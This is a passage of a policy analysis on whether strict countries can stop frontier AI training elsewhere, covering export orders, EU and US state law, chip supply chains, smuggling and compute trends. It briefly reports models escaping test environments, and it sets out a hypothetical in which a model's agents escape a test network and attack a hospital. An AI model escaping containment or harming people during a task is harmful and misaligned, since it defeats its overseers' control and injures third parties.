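Anthropic launched Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department told the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) quotes the directive. The order arose from fears about hacking. Graylin and Rosenwasser call it the first American export control on an AI model itself, rather than on the chips used to train it.

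Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone, including Americans. According to LBC (2026), Amazon's cloud business said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. The order may also have affected Anthropic's own staff. Graylin and Rosenwasser estimate that up to 70 percent of technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born, though some of them will have become citizens.

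Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and warned that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases by frontier developers. The government withdrew the order about three weeks later. Observer points out that officials had cut off and then restored access to these models without any new law.

Graylin and Rosenwasser write that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order, under a licence that lets almost anyone use it, and advertised access without borders. CAISI says the weights came out on 16 June, so Z.ai may have launched the model before publishing them. Rio de Janeiro's city government also published a model built on Qwen that weekend, and the Japanese company Sakana promoted its own system as free from "the risk of export controls".

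GLM-5.2 was less capable than the models Anthropic had withdrawn. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes it as probably the best open model at its release, with overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2 from December 2025. CAISI did not test Fable 5 or Mythos 5, but it tested the earlier Mythos Preview. On a test of building attacks from known flaws in the Chrome browser's code, Mythos Preview scored 57 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent. On a private programming test, the scores were 80 and 42 percent. The two were nearly level on graduate-level science questions, at 93 and 91 percent, so customers doing that kind of work might hardly have noticed the difference. On 17 June, Fable 5 scored 60 and GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, a combined score, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026).

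Moonshot announced a stronger open model, Kimi K3, a month later, on 16 July. Within a day it had overtaken Fable 5 on a leaderboard for designing web pages and apps, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). But British and American government testers found that it was still far behind the leading American models at cyberattacks, The Decoder reports. The June order was about cyberattacks, so it had not become pointless by July.

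Graylin and Rosenwasser say the timing of GLM-5.2's release was no coincidence. Z.ai may have chosen the release date and slogan in response to the order, but the order can't have caused it to build the model, which would have taken far longer than a day. The release also fits the company's normal schedule. Epoch lists GLM-4.6 in September 2025, GLM-4.7 in December, GLM-5 in February and GLM-5.1 in April, at intervals of about seven to twelve weeks. GLM-5.2 came about ten weeks after GLM-5.1, so Z.ai would probably have released it in June anyway.

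The order did give foreign customers a reason to want an open model. It also hurt some of the people it might have protected. AISI points out that defenders can use the best closed models to prepare for the next open ones, but defenders everywhere lost access to two of those closed models for three weeks, while the developers of open models kept working.

### The most willing developer

The best open models are several months behind the best closed ones, even though no country with a frontier developer forbids publication. If the most lenient law set the level of open release, the two should be about equally good. OpenAI and Anthropic could lawfully publish their best models in the United States but choose not to. Epoch mentions safety, commercial and competitive reasons for leading laboratories to hold models back. A company that earns its money by selling access to a model has a reason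 not to give it away, regardless of the law.

Chinese developers don't all make the same choice either. By April 2026 Alibaba had kept its best model closed for the first time, and Transpacifica concluded from other companies' behaviour that this was a business decision. DeepSeek and Moonshot still published strong models, so people could download a model close to the frontier. This is the unilateralist's curse again, but among developers instead of countries. One permissive country may have half a dozen companies able to publish such a model, and people everywhere can download one if any of those companies does.

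The Chinese government's position is important even though it has not refused any company permission to publish so far. A single American or Chinese company that stops publishing is easy to replace, but a Chinese ban would remove most of the companies willing to publish near the frontier. The level of open release would then depend on the most willing developer elsewhere, probably in the United States, where the law would permit it to publish.

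The draft export rules may already be influencing companies. Alibaba released its latest flagship model without its full weights, Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, link these decisions to the government's proposal to ban exports of AI tools for attacking sensitive systems. The draft's influence is hard to separate from the companies' own motives. Alibaba had started withholding its best model months before the draft, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models would soon be able to do real harm.

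Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai in July to encourage open source, and a Chinese standards body has begun drafting rules for how developers release open models. Other countries have little influence over any of this. *The Economist*, in an article carried by Hindustan Times, advises them to build data centres so that they can switch to open-weight models if the United States or China cuts them off. Even with data centres, they would fall further behind each month if Chinese developers stopped releasing open models and nobody replaced them.

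## When do a strict country's rules bind developers abroad?

After the EU required phones to charge through a USB-C port, Apple adopted the port worldwide. Lancieri and colleagues give this as an example of the Brussels effect, in which a company that makes one product for everyone may build it to the strictest rules of any market it isn't willing to lose. Customers in lenient countries then get the stricter product too. The effect suggests that strict countries, rather than the most permissive one, decide how a product is regulated.

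Anu Bradford, the law professor who coined the term "Brussels effect", argues that a government can set rules for the world in this way under five conditions. It needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules, and stricter rules than other countries. The rules must apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers. Making separate versions must also cost companies more than selling one version everywhere.

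*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) divides a company's response to a strict country's rules into two decisions. The company first decides whether the strict market is still worth serving. If it stays, it then decides whether to sell the compliant product everywhere or keep a second version for other countries. A single version may cost more to run and put off some foreign customers, but the company avoids developing and maintaining two. Many websites seem to have chosen a single version after the EU's data protection law (GDPR) took effect in 2018. The paper cites a finding that 58 percent of popular websites gave Americans two of the law's main rights, to have their data erased and to take it elsewhere.

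### Does frontier AI meet the five conditions?

The EU has about 450 million people, and few developers would want to lose them as customers. Complying costs little for a large company. *Red Teaming AI Policy* cites estimates of up to €400,000 for some AI systems, and even if compliance cost many times more for a frontier model, that would be little compared with the cost of training it. Most countries have much smaller markets. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, write that even Britain lacks the EU's power to shape markets.

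The EU is also becoming more able to enforce its rules. A panel of 60 experts advises the European Commission on AI, and etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself. The Commission will still depend on developers for much of what it knows, especially about models they haven't released.

European rules are stricter than American ones in most respects. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the EU's AI Act covers more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law. By public estimates, only three models exceeded California's computing threshold as of May 2026, while about fifteen more exceeded the EU's, which is ten times lower.

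However, CSIS doubts that the Brussels effect explains why European and American rules have so much in common. President Biden's 2023 executive order set an influential computing threshold before the EU had finished its Act, and many of the same companies and experts advised both American and European governments. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported California's SB 1047 and then helped lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice for developers. A company that publishes a safety plan satisfying both sets of rules may therefore not be doing so because of European law.

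Market-access rules easily meet the fourth condition because European customers stay in Europe wherever a developer trains its models, but a rule against training in Europe doesn't meet it, since the developer can train elsewhere.

The fifth condition, the cost of making separate versions, varies by requirement. Siegmann and Anderljung expect companies to avoid "early forking", splitting a product into two versions early in development. For a frontier model, early forking could mean paying for two training runs. A company can cheaply limit a change made after training, such as an on-screen label, to one country.

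| What the rule requires | Cheapest way to comply | Likely effect in other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Keep certain material out of the training data | Train one model without it | Everyone gets the same model |
| Test for dangerous abilities | Test the model once | Everyone gets a tested model |
| Protect the weights from theft | Secure the computers that hold them | Everyone benefits |
| Label AI-generated content | Turn on labels for local users | Little |
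| Don't offer the model here | Block local users | None |

The last row matters most for the ten-country case. Siegmann and Anderljung think prohibitions are generally unlikely to spread through the Brussels effect, because they remove a product from the market instead of changing it. A strict market can therefore influence how developers test and secure models they want to sell there, but it has much less influence over whether they train models that would be prohibited there.

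### How the EU reaches developers outside Europe

The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It can also apply to AI systems, which combine a model with other software, if someone uses their output in the EU. For instance, the Act could apply to an American firm that ran a system in Texas to rank job applicants for a German employer, even if the firm had never sold the system in Europe.

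A foreign developer of a general-purpose model normally has to appoint a representative in the EU whom the authorities can contact. Otherwise, the developer has the same duties as a European one. Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents. The voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for those reports, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for harm to someone's health. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the code, but Meta refused.

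Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from these developers, evaluate their models, and order them to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the EU market. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3 percent would be €600 million.

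The Commission first used these powers in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it sent one set of requests about safety, security and outside testing to developers it did not name. It sent another to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Mätzler adds in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. Chinese companies received requests too, according to the news site Arab48 (2026). In October the Commission was still reviewing the answers and had not announced any breach or penalty.

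These requests show that the EU can question developers on other continents, but not yet that it can make them change a model. The case of Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition database from photographs on the internet, suggests that enforcement could be difficult. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands have fined it tens of millions of euros in total, but they have struggled to collect because Clearview has no office in the EU and disputes that European law applies to it. A frontier developer with offices and millions of paying customers in Europe has much more to lose than Clearview.

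### How American states reach developers elsewhere

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, partly regulates local companies, because several leading developers are based in the state. But the law defines the companies it covers by size, and having headquarters in Texas or London doesn't exempt a developer. The full duties apply to companies that have trained a model above the law's computing threshold and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies have to report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

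New York's RAISE Act ended up with the same size criteria, but sets a 72-hour deadline for most incident reports. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It could therefore bind a developer that served customers in New York but trained its model elsewhere. Illinois's SB 315 adds a mandatory outside audit, which California and New York considered and dropped.

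An American state can generally take an outside company to court only if the company has enough connection with the state, such as sales there. The Constitution also limits how much a state can burden business in other states. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though farmers in other states raised nearly all of the pigs. Because that law applied to meat sold in California, a company could still argue that a state goes too far if it regulates a model that nobody has offered to the state's residents.

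The size thresholds may exclude more foreign developers than these legal limits do. The leading Chinese open models of last winter appear to have been trained with less than a tenth of the computing power at which California's law applies, so the law would probably not have covered their developers even if they had been based in California.

### Comply, evade or leave

In the model by Lancieri and colleagues, the government first decides whether to regulate. A company can then comply, evade the rule or leave the market, and the government can tolerate evasion or step up enforcement.

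Suppose a developer earns €1 billion a year in a strict country, and complying with a testing rule would cost €100 million. Complying is clearly better than leaving. But if the only penalty for evasion is a €600 million fine, evading the rule costs less on average than complying as long as the chance of being fined is below one in six. The government can make compliance the better choice by inspecting more often or by threatening to block the product.

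Now suppose the country bars the developer from selling anything there unless it abandons a dangerous model worldwide. If that model would earn €5 billion a year elsewhere, the developer will leave the €1 billion market and keep the model. But if several strict countries worth €6 billion together made the same demand, the developer would do better to abandon the model. A market-access rule of this kind, which the AI Act does not contain, could prevent a training run abroad, but only if the strict countries' business is worth more than the model.

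A company may also follow the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. *Red Teaming AI Policy* calls this "avoision", a mixture of avoidance and evasion. After the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, some seed producers altered plants with radiation or chemicals instead, which gave similar results without legally counting as genetic modification. An AI company might have an employee approve a system's decisions and then claim that the system isn't autonomous enough for the Act to cover it. The Act is too new for there to be much evidence that companies do this.

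Lancieri and colleagues see four possible outcomes when many governments regulate at once. Countries may keep different rules and tolerate some evasion, agree on common rules, follow one powerful market's rules, or split into separate markets with separate products. The researchers consider a Brussels effect for AI unlikely in the short to medium term because governments see AI as a matter of security and economic independence. They expect countries to set their own policies on computing power and training data while cooperating where it benefits them. Lancieri (2025) suggests in *AI regulation* that countries with similar interests may form clubs with common rules.

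This seems plausible, although the reasoning relies on comparisons with fields such as privacy and competition law, and the model doesn't estimate how likely each outcome is. Lancieri and colleagues also write that a company's withdrawal from a strict country protects that country's citizens, but it doesn't protect them against attacks from abroad.

### How companies have responded so far

Companies have used several of these responses, sometimes for a single product. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored the service about four weeks later and added an age check for Italian users and a form that let people across the EU object to the use of their data for training. Shortly before ChatGPT returned to Italy, OpenAI also gave users everywhere a way to keep their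 conversations out of training. It didn't have to make that last change worldwide, and it may have planned it anyway.

Lancieri and colleagues mention that Meta and Apple delayed or avoided AI launches in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. Apple held back its AI features in the EU in 2024 and released them on iPhones there the following spring. It blamed the EU's competition rules for digital platforms, so this is not evidence about the AI Act. Meta's licences for some of its open-weight models excluded Europeans altogether. In both cases people outside Europe got the product on the normal schedule, as one would expect if the most permissive country decided how frontier AI is regulated.

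The American order of June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide, and it is the clearest example of one government's restriction reaching everyone. As in Bradford's theory, the company couldn't easily treat customers differently. But the order worked mainly because Anthropic is an American company, and the EU has no comparable power over it.

### What market-access rules miss

A developer can use a model for months before selling it. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) says that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. It also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that developers' best internal models were about two months ahead of their public ones in early 2026. Developers increasingly use their internal models to write code and help build the models' successors, which may give the models access to valuable computers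 and sensitive information.

Pistillo calls it "an open question" whether the AI Act covers this kind of use. The Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service in the EU, which the Act defines to include supplying a system for the company's "own use in the Union". An American developer that gave staff in its Paris office an unreleased coding agent could therefore come under the Act. The Act might also apply if the agent ran in California and the Paris staff used its output.

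The model inside the agent is a harder case, because the duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the market. Recital 97, an introductory passage of the Act, says that a model counts as on the market once its developer has built it into a system and sells that system or puts it into service. Pistillo finds this the more persuasive argument that the Act covers internal models, since a model is much more useful to staff as part of a system with access to files and tools.

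But the same recital says the duties don't apply to purely internal processes if they aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The Act also exempts systems and models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development, as well as research and testing before a product goes on the market. A developer could argue that a model that designs other models is doing such research. Pistillo thinks the word "sole" limits the research exemption, so a model that also helps with ordinary business might not qualify.

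Such exemptions can allow a lot in practice. *Red Teaming AI Policy* gives the example of Japan, which killed about 330 whales a year under a rule that allowed whaling for scientific research.

Even the broadest reading of the Act requires some connection with Europe. If a developer uses a model only in its own country and shares none of the output with Europeans, it is hard to see how the Act would apply. By contrast, California's SB 53 expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use. That gives California, where several frontier developers are based, an advantage over the EU that does not depend on the size of its market.

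The EU can still use access to its market to ask developers about events before a sale. etailment reports that the Commission sent its August requests after models had escaped from their test environments, and links the requests to the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Signatories of the code of practice have also promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. A company that hopes to sell in Europe next year therefore has a reason to be careful now. The EU has little influence, however, over a developer that never intends to sell there.

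Some developers don't depend on selling their models to customers. A hedge fund could train a model to trade for itself, and a criminal group could use one for fraud. A government might build a model for its armed forces or intelligence services. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and a foreign defence ministry would be unlikely to cooperate with the Commission anyway. The Act can apply to developers that publish weights, even if they sell nothing, but it can't undo the release.

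### A model that causes harm before anyone can buy it

Suppose a developer in the permissive tenth country finishes training a model in January and plans to start selling it in July. Until then, its engineers use the model to write software and design its successor. In March, they test the model's hacking ability, and a fault in the test network lets its agents reach the internet. The agents break into the computers of a hospital in one of the nine strict countries and lock its patient records. Surgeons have to postpone an operation, and the patient suffers lasting harm.

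Even if all nine strict countries have banned the model, a sales ban doesn't help in March because there is no sale to stop. If one of them is in the EU, its lawyers could argue that someone "used" the model's output in the Union. That argument looks weak, because neither the developer nor the hospital meant to use anything there. Prosecutors could investigate a computer crime, and the hospital could sue for damages. Either action would happen only after the injury, and might require the tenth country's help to obtain evidence or enforce a judgment.

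The strict countries gain influence in July, when the developer wants to sell the model there. They can demand test results, insist on better security or refuse the model entry. If the developer expected this, it might have spent more on its test network in February. But if it cancels the launch and keeps the model for its own use, the strict countries lose most of that influence, unless they can threaten its sales of other products there.

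The outcome would have been somewhat different if the tenth country had a law like California's. The developer would have had to consider the dangers of internal use from the start, and to report the incident promptly because a loss of control had injured someone. California's law doesn't require permission for training or internal use, so the accident could still have happened. But the tenth country's officials would have had some information about the risk in January, and the power to punish the company if it ignored its own safety plan. The nine strict countries might not have learned that the model existed until the hospital's computers stopped working.

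## How many countries can host frontier training, and can the others cut them off?

A strict country that can't stop a training run abroad by closing its own market might still stop it by withholding chips. Whether that works depends on how many countries can host a frontier run and on who controls the hardware they need.

Only the United States and China have developers at or near the frontier. They account for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models, according to a chart by the writer Dror Poleg based on Epoch AI's database of notable models up to August 2026. Many more countries qualify if hosting AI data centres is enough. An Oxford University count found 33 that host them, 24 of which had chips suited to training advanced models, according to *Globalna AI računalna središta*, a July 2025 article in the Croatian magazine Mreža.

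In the earlier worked example, with two countries able to permit a harmful run, the chance that at least one would do so was 29 percent. With 24 countries, it would be 98 percent. The actual number of such countries is much closer to two at present, because most of the 24 have far too few chips.

### What a frontier run takes

California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations is a rough minimum for a frontier run. An H100 chip can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the precision developers often use for training, and they might get 40 percent of that in practice. A run lasting three months, or 7.8 million seconds, would therefore need

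10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (0.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 7.8 × 10<sup>6</sup>) ≈ 32,000 chips.

At 2025 prices, servers with that many chips would cost about $1.2 billion to buy, or $140 million to $280 million to rent for three months. They would draw roughly 45 megawatts. Quite a few rich countries could afford this.

A country could easily be capable by the legal definition and still be nowhere near the frontier, because the largest data centres are far bigger than the definition requires. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Chinese data centre in Inner Mongolia that cost $6.4 billion and supplies its computers with 170 megawatts. Epoch puts its capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, this is only 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Colossus 2 must therefore have the computing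 power of nearly 1.2 million H100s, enough for a run 36 times the size of California's threshold in the same three months.

Epoch estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share was 60 to 63 percent in each year from 2022 to 2024 and rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's figures.

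That leaves about 18 percent for all other countries. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world total at around 20 million H100-equivalents in May, so these countries may have had about 3.6 million. This is over a hundred times what the California-sized run needs, but it is scattered across many sites and owners. Britain, Germany and Japan used to be leading supercomputing countries but now play only marginal roles, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

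Electricity and money are further obstacles. The *Economist* article carried by Hindustan Times reports that a new data centre waits an average of two years for a grid connection in the United States, three in Britain and India, and three and a half in Germany and South Korea. OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised well over $100 billion, and according to the magazine, a state-backed rival that spent much less would not be credible. A shortage of skilled staff limits a host country less than it limits a developer, because researchers can run a training job from another continent. The host mainly needs people who can build and maintain the site.

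### Whose permission does a foreign-owned data centre need?

Some countries with no frontier developer of their own could host a foreign developer's frontier training run. In May 2025, for example, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 announced plans for a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi.

A site like that is subject to at least two governments. The United Arab Emirates' law would govern a training run on its territory. But the chips are American, and the United States has required licenses to export them to the Emirates and Saudi Arabia since 2023, as Lennart Heim explains in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*. If the developer is also American, the US government can regulate the company too.

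If the Emirates permitted a training run that the United States had forbidden, the US government could still block it by refusing the chip licence or ordering the developer not to train there. If the Emirates forbade a run that the United States permitted, the developer could train in Texas instead. A host country's AI law therefore matters less than its electricity and money, at least while it depends on American chips and developers.

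The host physically controls the building, so it could seize the chips and perhaps the weights stored there, but it would then struggle to replace the hardware. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the host's capacity would otherwise have grown at that rate, a year without new chips would leave it with 40 percent of what it would have had, and two years would leave it with 16 percent. In the first few months, it could still do a great deal of harm with what it had seized.

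American permission is also fairly easy for American companies to get. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exempts chips for companies headquartered in the United States if the exporter files certain reports. An American developer could therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, whatever it planned to train there. The rule is meant to keep computing power from China, and it contains no test of whether a model is dangerous. President Trump has talked about restricting American companies' data centres abroad, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says it is unclear what policy might follow.

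### Where governments could close the supply chain

Very few companies can make a leading AI chip, and they depend on one another. The table shows the supply chain from the factory's equipment to the customer.

| Stage | Who dominates it | What a refusal would do |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon | ASML in the Netherlands, the only maker of the most advanced type | Keep a country from making leading chips, but take years to have its full effect |
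| Fabrication | TSMC in Taiwan | Stop the supply of almost all new leading chips |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States | Limit how many AI chips anyone can finish |
| Chip design | Nvidia, followed by Google and Amazon | Cut off a particular country or customer |
| Cloud access | Five American companies | Cut off a customer within hours, including from chips already installed |

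Governments have only partly restricted sales at the first stage. The Netherlands has never let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China, but China still buys many older ones and made up 29.1 percent of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*. The three largest American toolmakers earned nearly $19 billion in China in their 2025 financial years.

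Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip and that Nvidia-designed chips provide over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power. Epoch estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world total at the end of 2025. The US government can give orders to those five companies, much as it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026. It can also pressure TSMC and ASML, because both rely on American technology.

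In the ten-country case, whether nine countries can stop the tenth from training a frontier model depends largely on which country is the tenth. If it is Brazil or Saudi Arabia and the United States is one of the nine, they can probably prevent a frontier run. If it is China, they can make the run slower and smaller. If the United States is the permissive country, the other nine have few good options. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could in theory stop supplying it, but most of the world's AI chips are already in the United States. Taiwan also relies on the United States for its defence, and TSMC has begun production there.

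### How have the controls on China worked?

China is the main test of whether chip controls can hold back a capable country. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022 and has since tightened and loosened the rules several times.

In January 2026 the United States loosened its export controls on Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials judge each application on its merits instead of presuming that they will refuse it. A seller may ship at most half as many units of a product to China and Macau as it ships to US customers, and an outside laboratory must check every shipment (Federal Register, 2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that three million H200s would give China more computing power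 than it could produce itself until at least 2028. Sales on that scale looked unlikely once the Chinese government discouraged its own laboratories from buying the chips. Still, the decision shows that one administration can relax the controls quickly, and nobody can take back chips that have already arrived.

#### Smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. This would be about a third of China's total, but only 3 percent of the world's. The plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

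Epoch estimated the figure in two ways. For the first, it added up the chips that, according to indictments and news investigations, had gone missing on the way to legitimate buyers, a total of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, guessing that the authorities and journalists had found about a quarter of the trade. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers selling banned chips in China by the amount each was likely to sell. The two methods gave 530,000 and 700,000. Estimates by the Center for a New American Security and ChinaTalk are fairly close to Epoch's, but they are weak confirmation because all three share some assumptions about dealers.

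Two alleged cases account for most of the missing chips. American prosecutors say employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that sent many of them on to China. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved that the rest went to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. He also said Nvidia had no proof that Megaspeed was involved (The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026)).

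Trade statistics also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips.

Smuggled chips make up 3 percent of the world total, far too few to cancel the American lead. But these 660,000 H100-equivalents are about twenty times what the California-sized run needs, so controls that leak this much are better at limiting the number of large runs a country can do than at preventing any single one.

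#### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them. An October 2023 rule barred companies from buying advanced chips for firms headquartered in China, but it didn't clearly cover renting time on those chips. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips, partly because data centres there served Chinese customers. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios said in summer 2026 that Moonshot AI had used advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to Gulf News' *Nvidia scandal*.

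The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in autumn 2026 that China had access to the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, about 1 million of them through foreign clouds. It expected the number in foreign clouds to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, as the Russian technology site ServerNews reports. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put the total in April at only 2.8 million, including rented chips. China added chips between the two estimates, but ChinaTalk also warns that remote access and smuggling are the two parts nobody can measure well.

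The rule of November 2026 is meant to stop most of this renting. Its limit of about 750 H100s covers linked data centres together, so operators can't easily stay under it by dividing the work. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an operator also needs a new American authorisation if it starts using already installed chips to serve Chinese-owned companies above the limit.

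The United States is also trying to make lenient hosts stricter. Under the rule, countries that "tolerate evasion" could face import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. Malaysia's trade minister had already said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, The Vanguard USA reports.

It is too early to say how well the rule works. Some existing suppliers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule could also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency used to advise companies that renting computing power was not subject to export controls. The agency also supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals, which Congress has not passed. It now says that existing law was enough.

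#### Making chips at home

China's other option is to replace American chips with its own. Epoch expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 unless Huawei gets foreign memory.

Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and will get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, a combined gap of about 100 to 1. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach only 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

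Chinese developers can train on these chips, though at greater cost and with less reliable software. The company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. If the claim is true, chip controls already can't stop China from training a very large model, though they can still limit how many it trains and keep it from training the largest ones.

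The chip controls have held back China's computing power much more than its models. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much training compute as China, but that China's best models are only six and a half months behind. It attributes part of the catching up to distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. A government that wanted to preserve the lead would have to control access to models as well as chips.

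### How long does the barrier last?

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, through better training methods, data and model designs. A run that needs 100,000 chips today will therefore need fewer in a few years. Estimates of how much the required computing falls each year range from about 3-fold to 60-fold, mostly because they measure different things.

The lowest estimate comes from Epoch's research on how well language models predict text. According to EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware*, the research found that the computing needed halves every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. That is an improvement of a little under 3 times a year. Predicting text is a consistent measure over a long period, but it misses much of what developers add after the initial training, such as practice at programming or multi-step reasoning.

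An estimate of about 6 times a year uses models' combined scores on many tests, which reflect those later improvements but may also reflect developers' efforts to do well on the tests. Estimates of 16 to 60 times a year measure how little computing a developer needs to match something a leading model has already done. That developer knows the goal is reachable, can copy published methods and may use distillation. The estimates also leave out the computing that went into the leading model. They are the least reliable, since developers rarely disclose how much computing they used.

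If the computing needed for a training run falls by a factor of r each year, it falls a hundredfold in log 100 ÷ log r years. The table applies this formula to a run that needs 100,000 chips today, assuming the type of chip and the length of the run stay the same.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Years until 10,000 chips are enough | Years until 1,000 are enough | Years until 100 are enough |
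|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 6 times | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 16 times | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 60 times | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

At 2025 prices, renting 1,000 H100s for three months costs about $4 million to $9 million. Almost any government could pay that, as could many companies and universities. Better chips would shorten the time it takes for training needs to fall to 1,000 chips, but if those needs halved only every fourteen months, the fall would take almost eight years.

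The two faster rows apply mainly to a country copying a model already on sale. If every developer able to build a certain dangerous model refrained from building it, the estimates of 3 or 6 times a year would be the better guide.

A fixed limit on chips also becomes less effective over time. The American limit on renting is far too low for a 100,000-chip run today. But if the number of chips needed for the same ability falls by a factor of 3 each year, an equally capable run would fit under the limit in about four and a half years. If it falls by a factor of 6, that would take less than three years. The government would have to keep lowering the limit to control the same ability, and more and more ordinary customers would then need a licence.

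The largest training runs are growing too. If they grew only as fast as chip sales, by a factor of 2.5 a year, the largest run would go from 100,000 chips to the equivalent of 4.7 million H100s in 4.2 years. A country with 1,000 chips could by then reproduce today's model, but it would have less than a four-thousandth of the computing power used for the newest one. Very few countries would be able to host frontier training, even though dozens could train models as capable as today's best.

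Which of these matters more depends on the danger. A model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon stays dangerous even when better models exist, so the number of countries able to train such a model keeps growing. In cyber defence, a hospital with a newer model may be able to find and fix the weaknesses that an older one could exploit. A country several years behind the frontier would be less of a threat if the hospital had made those repairs.

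## How have other international regimes dealt with countries that stay out?

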